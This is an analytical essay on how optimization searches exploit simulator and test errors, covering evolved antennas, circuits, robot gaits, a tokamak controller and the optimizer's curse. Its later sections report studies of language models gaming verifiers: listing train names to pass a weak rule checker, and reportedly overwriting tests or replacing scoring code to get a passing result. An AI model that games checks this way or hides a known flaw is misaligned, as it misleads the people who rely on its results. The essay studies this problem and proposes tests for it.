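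The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 megahertz, receive at about 7,209 megahertz, weigh less than 165 grams and fit into a space about 15 centimetres high and wide. Its gain had to be at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, which means radiating at least as strongly in those directions as an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which measures how much of the signal is reflected where the antenna meets its cable, was limited to 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving. A ratio of 1 means no reflection, and these limits correspond to reflecting about 0.8 and 4 per cent of the power.

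The antenna search was much more constrained than Sims's search for creatures. Every antenna had four identical wire arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next. The genome was a short program for drawing one arm, which could branch. Its commands added a straight piece of wire or changed direction. A second algorithm evolved arms without branches.

The simulator, NEC4, calculates how a wire antenna radiates. This is much easier to simulate than walking because nothing collides, and the program solves for a steady signal at one frequency, so errors can't build up from one time step to the next. The satellite was harder to include because it was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide. The researchers replaced it with an infinite metal plane during the search, then analysed the resulting antennas again on a plate with the size and shape of the satellite's top.

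They multiplied three numbers to get the score, and lower was better:

F = V · G · O

V is the product of the two VSWR values, with extra penalties for high ones. G is the penalty for weak gain:

G = 1 + 0.1 · Σ max(0, 0.5 − gain)

The sum covers directions 5 degrees apart. O adds a further penalty for each direction in which the gain is roughly zero or less.

The formula gives no credit for gain above 0.5 dBic and counts any VSWR below 1.1 as 1.1, so the best possible score is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. A search could still use a simulator error to reach these limits, but a larger error would not improve the score any further, whereas Sims's swimmers always scored higher by going faster.

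The 0.5 in the formula is also a safety margin. The mission required only 0, but Lohn and colleagues added 0.5, or about 12 per cent more power, to allow for simulation errors. They also simulated each design several times with small random changes to the wire radii and joint angles, and kept the worst score. They did this to allow for imprecise manufacturing, but it probably also removed some exploits. If a design scored well only because NEC4 miscalculated two wires that almost touched, a small change of angle would probably have ruined its score.

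The researchers built the best antenna from each algorithm and tested the branched one at NASA in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. They report that it met all the performance requirements, with a gain of 2 to 4 decibels over a wide range of angles, but the measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They blame a mismatch in the test equipment and predict that the antenna would pass with proper matching. They don't list simulated and measured gains side by side, so we can't tell how accurately NEC4 predicted the gain.

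The contractor's antenna didn't strictly meet the gain requirement, but the mission's managers accepted it. Designing and building it took about five person-months, compared with three for the evolved antenna.

The antenna tested in the chamber did not fly. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, explains that the mission's requirements changed while the first antennas were going through flight tests. The team evolved new designs with only minimal changes to the algorithms, and the satellites launched with one of these designs on 22 March 2006.

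### A controller for a fusion machine

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Tokamaks normally use several separate controllers, which take a lot of work to redesign for each new plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these controllers with a single neural network on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. The network reads the magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The researchers trained it entirely in simulation and ran it on the real machine without further adjustment.

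Their simulator combines circuit equations for the coils and the vessel with an equation that balances the magnetic force on the plasma against its pressure. Engineers already routinely used such models to design controllers. The simulator calculates five time steps for every command from the network, so the researchers could choose a time step that suited the equations.

The simulator doesn't calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma. Instead, it represents these processes with a few parameters, including the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance. At the start of each simulated run, the researchers drew new values for these parameters at random from ranges based on earlier experiments. The network never received the values, so it had to learn to handle all of them. The researchers also simulated delays, sensor noise and errors in the coil voltages.

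Random variation doesn't help much where the simulator is wrong. Degrave and colleagues knew of some conditions like this and kept the network away from them with a method they call learned-region avoidance. The method gives the network a large penalty for entering a forbidden region and, in many cases, ends the run. Perfect control earns 100 points per second, so if a one-second run ends this way after 0.3 seconds, the network has earned at most 30 of a possible 100 points, before the penalty. Over many runs it learns to stay out of the region, so the simulator's errors there don't matter.

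The researchers used the same approach for a fault in the real machine. A coil's power supply can get stuck at zero current if the network commands too low a voltage when the current changes direction. The researchers penalized currents near zero in the score instead of simulating the fault. The network learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current, which prevented the fault on the real machine.

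This is a better defence than patching exploits one at a time, because the network can never use the unreliable part of the simulator. But it works only if someone already knows which part is unreliable. Cheney's team, for example, would have had to know before seeing the evolved designs that collisions were inaccurate for small bodies.

The table gives the root mean square errors on the real machine. Degrave and colleagues considered 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres reasonable accuracy targets.

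| Plasma | Error in current (kiloamperes) | Error in shape (centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test with several changes of shape and position | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Tall plasma, 1.9 times as high as it is wide | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Heated plasma in a shape proposed for the ITER reactor | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| D-shaped plasma facing the opposite way from usual | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several places | 0.50 | 0.65 |

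These are good results, especially for the tall plasma, which is so unstable that a small vertical displacement grows by about 15 per cent between commands. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of another test. It was less accurate at placing the two points that define the snowflake, with a combined error of 3.7 centimetres, which is large for points that ended up only 6.6 centimetres apart.

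The errors measure how far the plasma was from its target, so they don't show how well the simulator predicted the plasma's motion. The network could correct small prediction errors because it received new measurements every tenth of a millisecond. An antenna can't make such corrections once it's built. The score also had an upper limit, as the antenna's did, because the best possible result was an exact match with the target.

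Nobody can measure the plasma's outline directly, so the researchers inferred it from magnetic sensor readings, using a program that assumes the same balance of forces as the simulator. If that assumption were wrong, both the simulated and inferred outlines could be wrong. But the inferred outlines typically agree with camera images to within about 1 centimetre, so a large hidden error seems unlikely.

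In some of Degrave and colleagues' tests, the network settled slightly away from the target. A network with memory might fix this, but they warn that it could specialize too much in the simulator's behaviour, as the Doom-playing controller did. They also say that their network isn't guaranteed to avoid sudden losses of the plasma, so a tokamak that can't tolerate such losses needs a separate safety system.

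### Gaits that a robot tests for itself

Walking robots are a harder case because their feet keep hitting the ground. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used a simulator to collect thousands of different gaits, then chose among them by testing on the real robot, rather than trying to make the simulator accurate enough to pick the best one.

The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. The researchers sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible categories. An evolutionary algorithm simulated millions of gaits in Open Dynamics Engine and kept the fastest in each category it could fill, about 13,000 in all. A trial on the real robot took roughly 8 seconds, so even a million trials would have taken three months without a break.

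The robot then tests a promising gait and measures its own speed with a camera. If the gait is slower than predicted, the program also lowers its predictions for similar gaits. After a single trial, and ignoring measurement error, the calculation is roughly

new prediction = simulated speed + s · (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

where s is the similarity between the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the simulator predicts 0.45 metres per second for a gait and the robot reaches only 0.20. A very similar gait (s = 0.8) with a simulated speed of 0.44 now has a prediction of 0.24. A very different one (s = 0.1) with a simulated speed of 0.40 still has a prediction of almost 0.38, so the robot would probably try that one next. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the best prediction for any gait.

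The researchers also damaged the robot in several ways, but the simulator always modelled an intact robot. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition of the robot | Standard hand-designed gait | Gait chosen by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
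| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The undamaged robot typically needed 3 trials and the damaged one 8, which took about a minute. *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot* (2021) later applied the same method with two map sizes, checked the evolved controllers on a physical robot, and found a trade-off between the speed of the final gait and the time needed to find it.

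We can't tell from these speeds how much slower a gait is on the real robot than in simulation. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) gives a figure, but for a four-legged robot from earlier experiments by Mouret's group. The gait with the best simulated score differed from its real score by more than 100 per cent. Its real score was presumably less than half its simulated score, since losing more than 100 per cent of the simulated score would mean walking backwards. The difference was less than 10 per cent for good gaits that the group had selected partly for being accurately simulated.

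The same simulator, modelling the same robot, was quite accurate for many gaits but not for the one found by searching for the highest score. The group ran a few trials on the real robot (they give 20 as an example) and used them to train a program to predict which gaits would transfer. The search then favoured gaits with both a high simulated score and good predicted accuracy. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis had tried three physics engines and found none notably more accurate than the others, so they considered this approach more promising than improving the simulator.

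Cully's method works without advance knowledge of which gaits are simulated accurately. If a gait is fast only because of a contact error, the robot loses one short trial and still has thousands of others to choose from. An ordinary search that returns only its best gait leaves no alternative if that gait fails. The method depends on failed trials having minor consequences, so it suits a small robot that can stumble safely but not a bridge.

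Training can also include real trials, as it did for the humanoid that Amigo and colleagues described in 2026. The humanoid succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with the real box, which is encouraging, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent.

### Circuits that exploited the laboratory

Dharna and colleagues argue that experiments can pick out the credible ones among an AI's surprising proposals. This works well against simulator errors, because a box that teleports in a simulation won't do so in reality. But if a search scores its designs by experiment, it can exploit the experiments too.

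In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a chip whose internal connections can be changed by software. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one using 100 of the chip's logic cells. He tested every candidate on the real chip, so there was no simulator to exploit.

Engineers normally include a clock that makes every part of a circuit wait until the others have settled, so that small differences in timing don't matter. Thompson left the clock out, so the circuits could evolve to use those differences. The final circuit did the job, but it relied on cells that had no wired path to the output, and it worked less well when he fixed their state. It also became unreliable outside the roughly 10-degree-Celsius range the chip had been exposed to during evolution, and its performance dropped when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

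Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal by itself. They scored circuits on their output signal. One of the resulting circuits was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Its output oscillated as required, but the circuit wasn't generating the oscillation and would have produced no signal in a room without computers.

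The radio waves and the electrical quirks of Thompson's chip were real, unlike the false energy that drove Sims's swimmers. A more accurate measurement would only have confirmed that both circuits worked. But the effects were specific to the test setup, and a user with a different chip or in a different room wouldn't have them. In a sense this is the reverse of missing physics, because a laboratory can include effects that the finished product won't encounter.

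Repeating a test in the same place won't reveal this kind of exploit. An engineer has to change conditions that should make no difference, such as the copy of the device, the room or the temperature. Testing NASA's antenna in an anechoic chamber did part of this by keeping out stray signals and reflections. Bird and Layzell's receiver would probably have failed immediately in such a chamber.

Relying on local effects is sometimes acceptable. Cully's robot chooses a gait for its own damage, so it doesn't matter if that gait is useless to any other robot. Thompson's circuit would be fine for someone who planned to use only that chip at a steady temperature. A manufacturer who wants thousands of copies could instead test each candidate on several chips at different temperatures and score it by its worst result, much as Lohn and colleagues did with their randomly altered antennas.

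## What the cases share and what they predict for AI designs

In most of the searches that exploited a simulator, nobody tested the result outside the simulator, often because nobody planned to build it. The table compares these searches with ones that ended in a test on real hardware or, for the Doom player, in the real game.

| Case | Optimizer | Error | Warning sign | Patch or safeguard | Test outside the simulator |
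|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's virtual creatures | Evolution | False energy from integration and collisions | Impossible speed and jumps | Repairs to the simulator | None |
| Soft robots | Evolution | Long time steps for small bodies | Vibrating bodies with few cells | Adjusted time step, more damping, larger minimum size | None reported |
| Aircraft brakes | Evolution | Huge forces recorded as zero | Near-perfect scores almost immediately | Not reported | None reported |
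| Carbon clusters | Evolution | No repulsion between coinciding atoms | All atoms at one point | Rule against shared positions | None reported |
| Stiff structures | Gradient methods | False stiffness at corner joints | Checkerboard pattern | Filters | Not needed, because a finer analysis shows the error |
| Hide-and-seek | Reinforcement learning | Walls that let ramps through | Ramps outside the arena | Penalty for removing objects | None |
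| Doom player | Evolution | Fireballs that vanished | Low score in the real game | More randomness in the predictions | Real game |
| Humanoid lifting a box | Reinforcement learning | Box that teleported into the hand | Box stayed put in reality | Retraining on real recordings | Real robot |
| Solar panels | Language-model search | No weight, and slivers without shadows | Floating panels, stacks of slivers | Connectivity check, overlap penalties | None reported |
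| Satellite antenna | Evolution | None found | – | Safety margin, random variations | Radio test chamber |
| Tokamak controller | Reinforcement learning | Inaccuracy in certain conditions | Known in advance | Penalty for entering those conditions | Real tokamak |
| Six-legged robot | Evolution | Gaits slower than predicted | Measured speed | Real trials after the search | Real robot |

Most of the errors occurred under conditions people didn't normally simulate, such as very fast motion, enormous forces, atoms almost on top of each other, or slivers less than a millimetre across. The checkerboard is an exception, because its error affected the most ordinary element in the program. The type of optimizer mattered less than one might expect. The number of trials ranged from hundreds of rounds for a checkerboard to hundreds of millions of games for some hide-and-seek strategies.

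Most patches blocked a single exploit. Filters and the tokamak penalties worked better because they ruled out a whole class of designs or conditions. The antenna and tokamak scores also had ceilings, which limited how much an error could raise them. But a ceiling alone doesn't prevent exploits, since an overflow gave some brake programs a perfect score.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from these cases to designs that an AI proposes goes as follows:

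1. A simulator overrates some of the designs it can represent.
2. An optimizer keeps designs with high scores, whatever caused the score.
3. A longer search tries more designs and so reaches rarer errors.
4. Without a physical test, nothing in the search corrects an overrated score.

If these hold, the winning design will tend to perform worse than its score, and more searching will tend to widen the gap. The design may still be good, or even the best one available.

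The first premise is hard to dispute, because every simulator approximates. It doesn't require the simulator to overestimate performance on average. The second applies to any search that selects by score alone. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that do research, where a higher score can come from a better search or a flawed evaluator, and a leaderboard looks the same either way.

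The fourth premise is slightly too strong, because an energy check, a second solver or a proven upper limit can catch some errors without anyone building the design. But each catches only the errors it doesn't share with the simulator. A second ray tracer would probably have exposed the slivers in the solar panel search, but it would not have caught the floating panels, because it would also calculate only light.

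### How far the winning score exceeds the truth

Suppose a search compares three equally good designs, and the simulator's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 per cent. Each design's score is right on average. But the search keeps the highest of the three scores, which usually has a positive error and is on average 0.85 per cent too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University described this effect in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse.

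For n equally good designs with independent errors, the average excess, measured in standard deviations, is

κ(n) = ∫ x · n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x) dx

Here f is the bell curve and F(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's values for up to 10 alternatives. The same integral gives the values for more than 10.

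| Designs compared | Average excess of the winning score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of designs tested. If the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the best of 100 designs scores about 5 per cent too high, and the best of a million scores almost 10 per cent too high.

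If each design's score is right on average, the winner's score can't be too low on average, even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. Call the highest-scoring design W and the truly best design B. W scores at least as high as B, but its true value is no higher than B's, so W's error (score minus true value) is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero, so W's must average zero or more.

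Equally good designs are the worst case, because when some designs are clearly better, the search can often pick the right one despite the errors. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average excess of 0.54 for three designs whose true values are one standard deviation apart. Smith and Winkler had originally published 0.22 because of an error in their simulation model, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

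For larger searches, let s be the standard deviation of the designs' true quality and e that of the simulator's errors. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the winning score exceeds the truth by an average of

κ(n) · e² / √(s² + e²)

A simulator can be accurate enough to find a promising type of design but too inaccurate to refine it. Early in a search, designs may differ a lot. With s at 10 per cent, e at 2 per cent and 10,000 designs, the winner appears about 39 per cent better than average and is actually about 38 per cent better. Later, the search may be comparing small variations on one good design. If s has fallen to 1 per cent, the winner appears 8.6 per cent better than average but is actually only 1.7 per cent better.

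Errors that all designs share do less harm. If a program underestimates every car's drag by 10 per cent, it still ranks the cars correctly. Related designs usually share some of their errors, so a million variations on one shape count as far fewer than a million independent designs in these formulas.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. A program kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a small set of questions, and Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 separate questions. In a preregistered study, the final instructions' scores on the selection questions were 13 to 20 percentage points too high when there were 16 of those questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when there were 256.

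More questions helped because much of the error came from which questions were in the set. Simulator errors are usually harder to average out. If a program underestimates the drag of a particular wing, it will give the same wrong answer however many times it is run. Hu and Tang also found that testing on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The equivalent for a simulator is to check the design with a solver that has different errors, or with a physical test.

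### Large errors that ordinary checks miss

The bell curve leaves out the kind of error that appears most often in the table. In these cases, the simulator worked well for most designs and was wildly wrong for a few. If a fraction p of designs triggers such an error, the chance of finding at least one in n random trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each design has a 1 in 10,000 chance (p) of revealing the error. A check of 100 designs then has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, a search through 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance, and a search through 100,000 has a 99.995 per cent chance.

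For example, a simulator might be accurate to about 1 per cent for most designs but overrate one in 10,000 by 50 per cent. The rare error adds only 0.005 per cent to the average score, so it barely affects any overall measure of accuracy. An engineer who builds and tests 100 random designs will almost certainly conclude that the simulator is excellent, which is correct for ordinary designs. But if no accurately scored design can make up a 50 per cent advantage, a search through 100,000 designs will almost always choose an overrated one, so the engineer's tests are almost no help in judging the winner's score.

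If a simulator passes 100 random tests without a failure, an engineer can rule out only error rates above about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Real validation tests are usually even less informative about the design an optimizer selects, because engineers test designs that people already build rather than random ones, and these may never trigger the error. A thousand more tests of ordinary aircraft landings wouldn't have exposed the overflow in the brake simulator.

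A search isn't random either, which can make an exploit more or less likely than the formula predicts. Selection can lead the search toward an error, but the search may never reach that error if all the neighbouring designs score badly. The formula is therefore most useful for showing how little a hundred successful tests can rule out.

### What the anecdotes can't tell us

Collections of stories about exploits can't show how common exploits are, because they don't count the searches that went well. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists about digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose a "greatest hits" collection of 32. They suggest a survey of how often researchers experience such surprises. Dharna and colleagues present 26 more anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, and invite readers to send in others.

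Other biases make exploits look less common. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually publish only the experiments that succeeded and treat exploits as obstacles. Researchers also can't report exploits they didn't notice. So we don't know whether the collections overall make exploits look more or less common than they are.

The argument requires only that the simulator overrates some designs and that the search selects by score. It doesn't depend on how often exploits occur, but any practical decision does. An engineer with one prototype to build would want to know whether the chance of an exploit is 2 per cent or 60 per cent.

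Audits that count errors in every run are more useful here. At the rates Zhou and colleagues found, the chance of at least one contact error in 100 attempts is about 98 per cent on RoboTwin, 81 per cent on RoboCasa and 39 per cent on LIBERO, even though the robot policies weren't searching for errors. A search would easily find errors this common.

Most of these errors made the robot fail, so they wouldn't be worth keeping. Judging by the replays, an ejection may have helped LingBot-VA in only about 4 per cent of its attempts at the five container tasks, where such errors were unusually frequent.

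### Exploits that look reasonable

People may not catch an exploit unless the design looks absurd. Nearly every unbuilt case in the table did look absurd, but those were also the easiest cases to notice. An exploit that makes an ordinary wing look 3 per cent better is less likely to be noticed or reported.

Sometimes only a specialist can see the problem. Lehman and colleagues describe how Marc Schoenauer's team used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The search produced layouts that scored very high on a standard geological measure, and the team was delighted. Then an expert said that nobody with even a little experience of seismic data could accept those layouts. A team without access to such an expert could easily have published the result.

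Rejecting every result that looks absurd would also discard good designs. Cully's search for gaits included a category in which none of the robot's six feet ever touched the ground, which the team thought was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, Babak Hodjat evolved programs for a logic task and got one that seemed to have too few rules to work. He suspected an exploit, so he tested the program on every possible input, and it was correct every time. The program relied on the order in which the computer evaluated its rules.

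Hodjat could settle the question because the task had a limited number of inputs. Engineers can't test a bridge under every possible load, but they can change things that shouldn't affect the result. A real design performs the same if they rotate it relative to the calculation grid, move it away from the origin, or express its dimensions in centimetres instead of metres. That last test would have exposed the faulty PhysX threshold. These tests are easy to run, and engineers can use them without guessing what the exploit looks like. They won't catch missing physics, though, because a panel that floats in the simulator will still float when rotated.

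### Better solvers and solvers written by AI

Mature solvers have fewer errors, which weakens the argument. PhysX 5.4.0 fixed the threshold that caused the false contacts in RoboTwin. Zhou and colleagues also mention Rigid IPC, a method that guarantees no time step ends with one body inside another. This rules out the overlaps behind many contact exploits. But the five benchmarks they audited run on PhysX and MuJoCo, which don't give this guarantee.

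Making a solver's errors rarer also doesn't help much if engineers run proportionally more trials. If an error becomes a tenth as common and engineers run ten times as many trials, the expected number of designs that exploit it stays the same. That number falls only if the solver improves faster than computing gets cheaper, or if the error disappears completely.

A good solver can still receive bad input. In LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states had objects inside the floor or the table, up to 37.7 millimetres deep. MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 metres per second, but they came to rest before the policy acted, so the scores hardly changed. The policy succeeded in 96.2 per cent of attempts that began with these overlaps and 94.8 per cent of the others. Under a different score, such as the height an object reaches, the push could have mattered a lot.

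AI systems now write solvers too, and these solvers have had no time to mature. In *WorldSolver*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI systems 168 tasks based on computer graphics papers, including cloth, fluids, rigid bodies and elastic solids. Each system had 30 minutes to write a solver that would reproduce a described phenomenon. The researchers then checked whether the solver ran, whether its video looked right, and whether the motion obeyed laws such as conservation of mass. They hid the physical checks from the systems.

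The best overall scores were 48.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the videos, so its small lead may not mean much. Its solvers produced valid output on 82 per cent of the tasks but reached a fairly modest score of 60 out of 100 on only 41 per cent. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 79 and 37 per cent.

These were difficult tasks with a short deadline, and an engineer would more likely ask an AI to adapt an established engine. But if a solver runs and produces a plausible video, someone might connect it to an optimizer without further checks. The risk is greater if the same AI writes the solver and proposes the designs, because a mistaken belief about physics could then affect both.

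### Why some designs work anyway

The antenna, the tokamak controller and the six-legged robot show that a search in simulation can produce designs that work. Lehman and colleagues report that Peter Bentley evolved tables in the 1990s, scoring them on having a flat top, standing upright under a load and being light enough to carry. Someone built one of them, and it stayed in use for nearly two decades.

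These successes are consistent with the argument above, which predicts only that winners will tend to be overrated. When designs differ a lot in true quality, the winner can be almost as good as its score. The successes do rule out the stronger claim that every optimized design fails.

The successful projects also had advantages that many searches lack, such as simple physics, constant feedback or thousands of alternatives to try. An engineer who searches freely for a new type of structure, with no upper limit on the score and only one chance to build it, shouldn't expect the same success rate. Teams also have less reason to write about prototypes that failed, so the published cases overrepresent successes.

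### Whether an AI would report the flaw

Unlike an evolutionary algorithm, a language model might recognize when a design exploits a simulator error, as Antigravity did with the levitating solar panels. An AI that understands physics could check every design for such errors and tell the engineer when a high score depends on one.

Understanding the task isn't enough to prevent shortcuts if training rewards the score. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that explained the direction, such as "trains with a red car go east." Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A simple checker accepted these answers because every label was correct. The researchers detected the shortcut by renaming the trains, which breaks a list of names but not a general rule.

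GPT-5-mini produced 0 shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at the highest. Across all models, the ten easiest levels of the test produced 40 shortcuts and the ten hardest produced 458. In these tests, more thinking and harder problems led to more exploits. This is worrying for engineering, because people would most want to use an expensive AI on problems too hard for them.

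Helff and colleagues also provide the best evidence for the opposite view. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral took no shortcuts on the same tasks. These models differ from GPT-5 in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but a second experiment does. The researchers trained two copies of one model, one with the simple checker and the other with the checker that used renamed trains. The first copy increasingly learned the shortcut, while the second hardly used it. Greater ability therefore doesn't have to lead to more exploitation, because the result depends on what the training rewards.

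The calculation with one design in 10,000 applies only to a search that finds an error by chance, not to an AI that knows a design is flawed and proposes it anyway. An AI that has read the solver's source code could exploit the error on its first trial. The same knowledge would let an honest AI avoid the error or report it, which evolution could not do.

None of the physical designs in the table is a documented case of an AI knowingly exploiting a flaw. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because only the solar panel search used a language model. The closest examples come from software and logic. Helff and colleagues cite reports of models that overwrote tests or replaced the scoring code to get a passing result, including a 2025 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

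In the researchers' own experiments, some models presented the list of trains as a rule by naming one particular car from each train. This could be concealment, but a model might also have used that format only because the task asked for a rule. The researchers saw only the commercial models' answers, which aren't enough to determine what a model knew.

### Predictions and when they should fail

Engineers can test the argument by saving the best design after 100, 10,000 and a million trials and rescoring all three with a more accurate solver. The gap between the original and rescored results should grow with the number of trials. If the errors are all small and normally distributed, the gap should grow by about half between 100 and 10,000 trials and by about another quarter between 10,000 and a million. A sudden jump would suggest that the search had found a rare, large error. The gap shouldn't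 grow much if the designs share most of their errors, or if good designs can reach the maximum score without exploiting errors.

The highest-scoring designs should also lose more than randomly chosen ones when a second solver is used to rescore them. An engineer could compare the top 20 with 20 random others from the same search. If both groups lose 10 per cent, the simulator's scores are too high in general and the search hasn't made the error worse. If the top group loses 30 per cent and the others lose 2, the search has probably selected for the error. The comparison will probably miss an exploit if both solvers leave out the same physics.

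Small improvements found in simulation should often disappear when someone builds the design. If a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, a 3 per cent gain found among thousands of similar designs is probably mostly error. The exception is a winning design so similar to the one it beats that the simulator misjudges both by the same amount. The best solar cavity's 2.9 per cent gain over the open cube might be real for this reason, even if both simulated yields are wrong.

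Exploits should last longest in fields where physical tests are slow or expensive, such as the design of dams or reactors. The exceptions should be fields where engineers can prove a limit on performance or test a cheap scale model that obeys the same physics.

An AI trained only on simulated scores should exploit more errors as it becomes more capable and gets more time to think. Researchers could test this by planting a known error in a simulator, giving several models the same design problem, and counting how often each model uses the error, reports it, or does both. If stronger models report the error more often and use it less, the prediction is wrong for those models. The prediction should also fail if training includes scores from physical tests or from a solver without the error, as the experiment with the renamed trains suggests.

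Designs optimized in a solver that an AI has just written should lose more of their score than designs optimized in an established engine. The difference should shrink if the new solver checks energy, momentum and overlap at every step and rejects any design that fails a check. It could disappear for simple problems with exact solutions, such as a swinging pendulum, where an engineer can compare the solver's results with the exact solution over the whole range that the search can reach.
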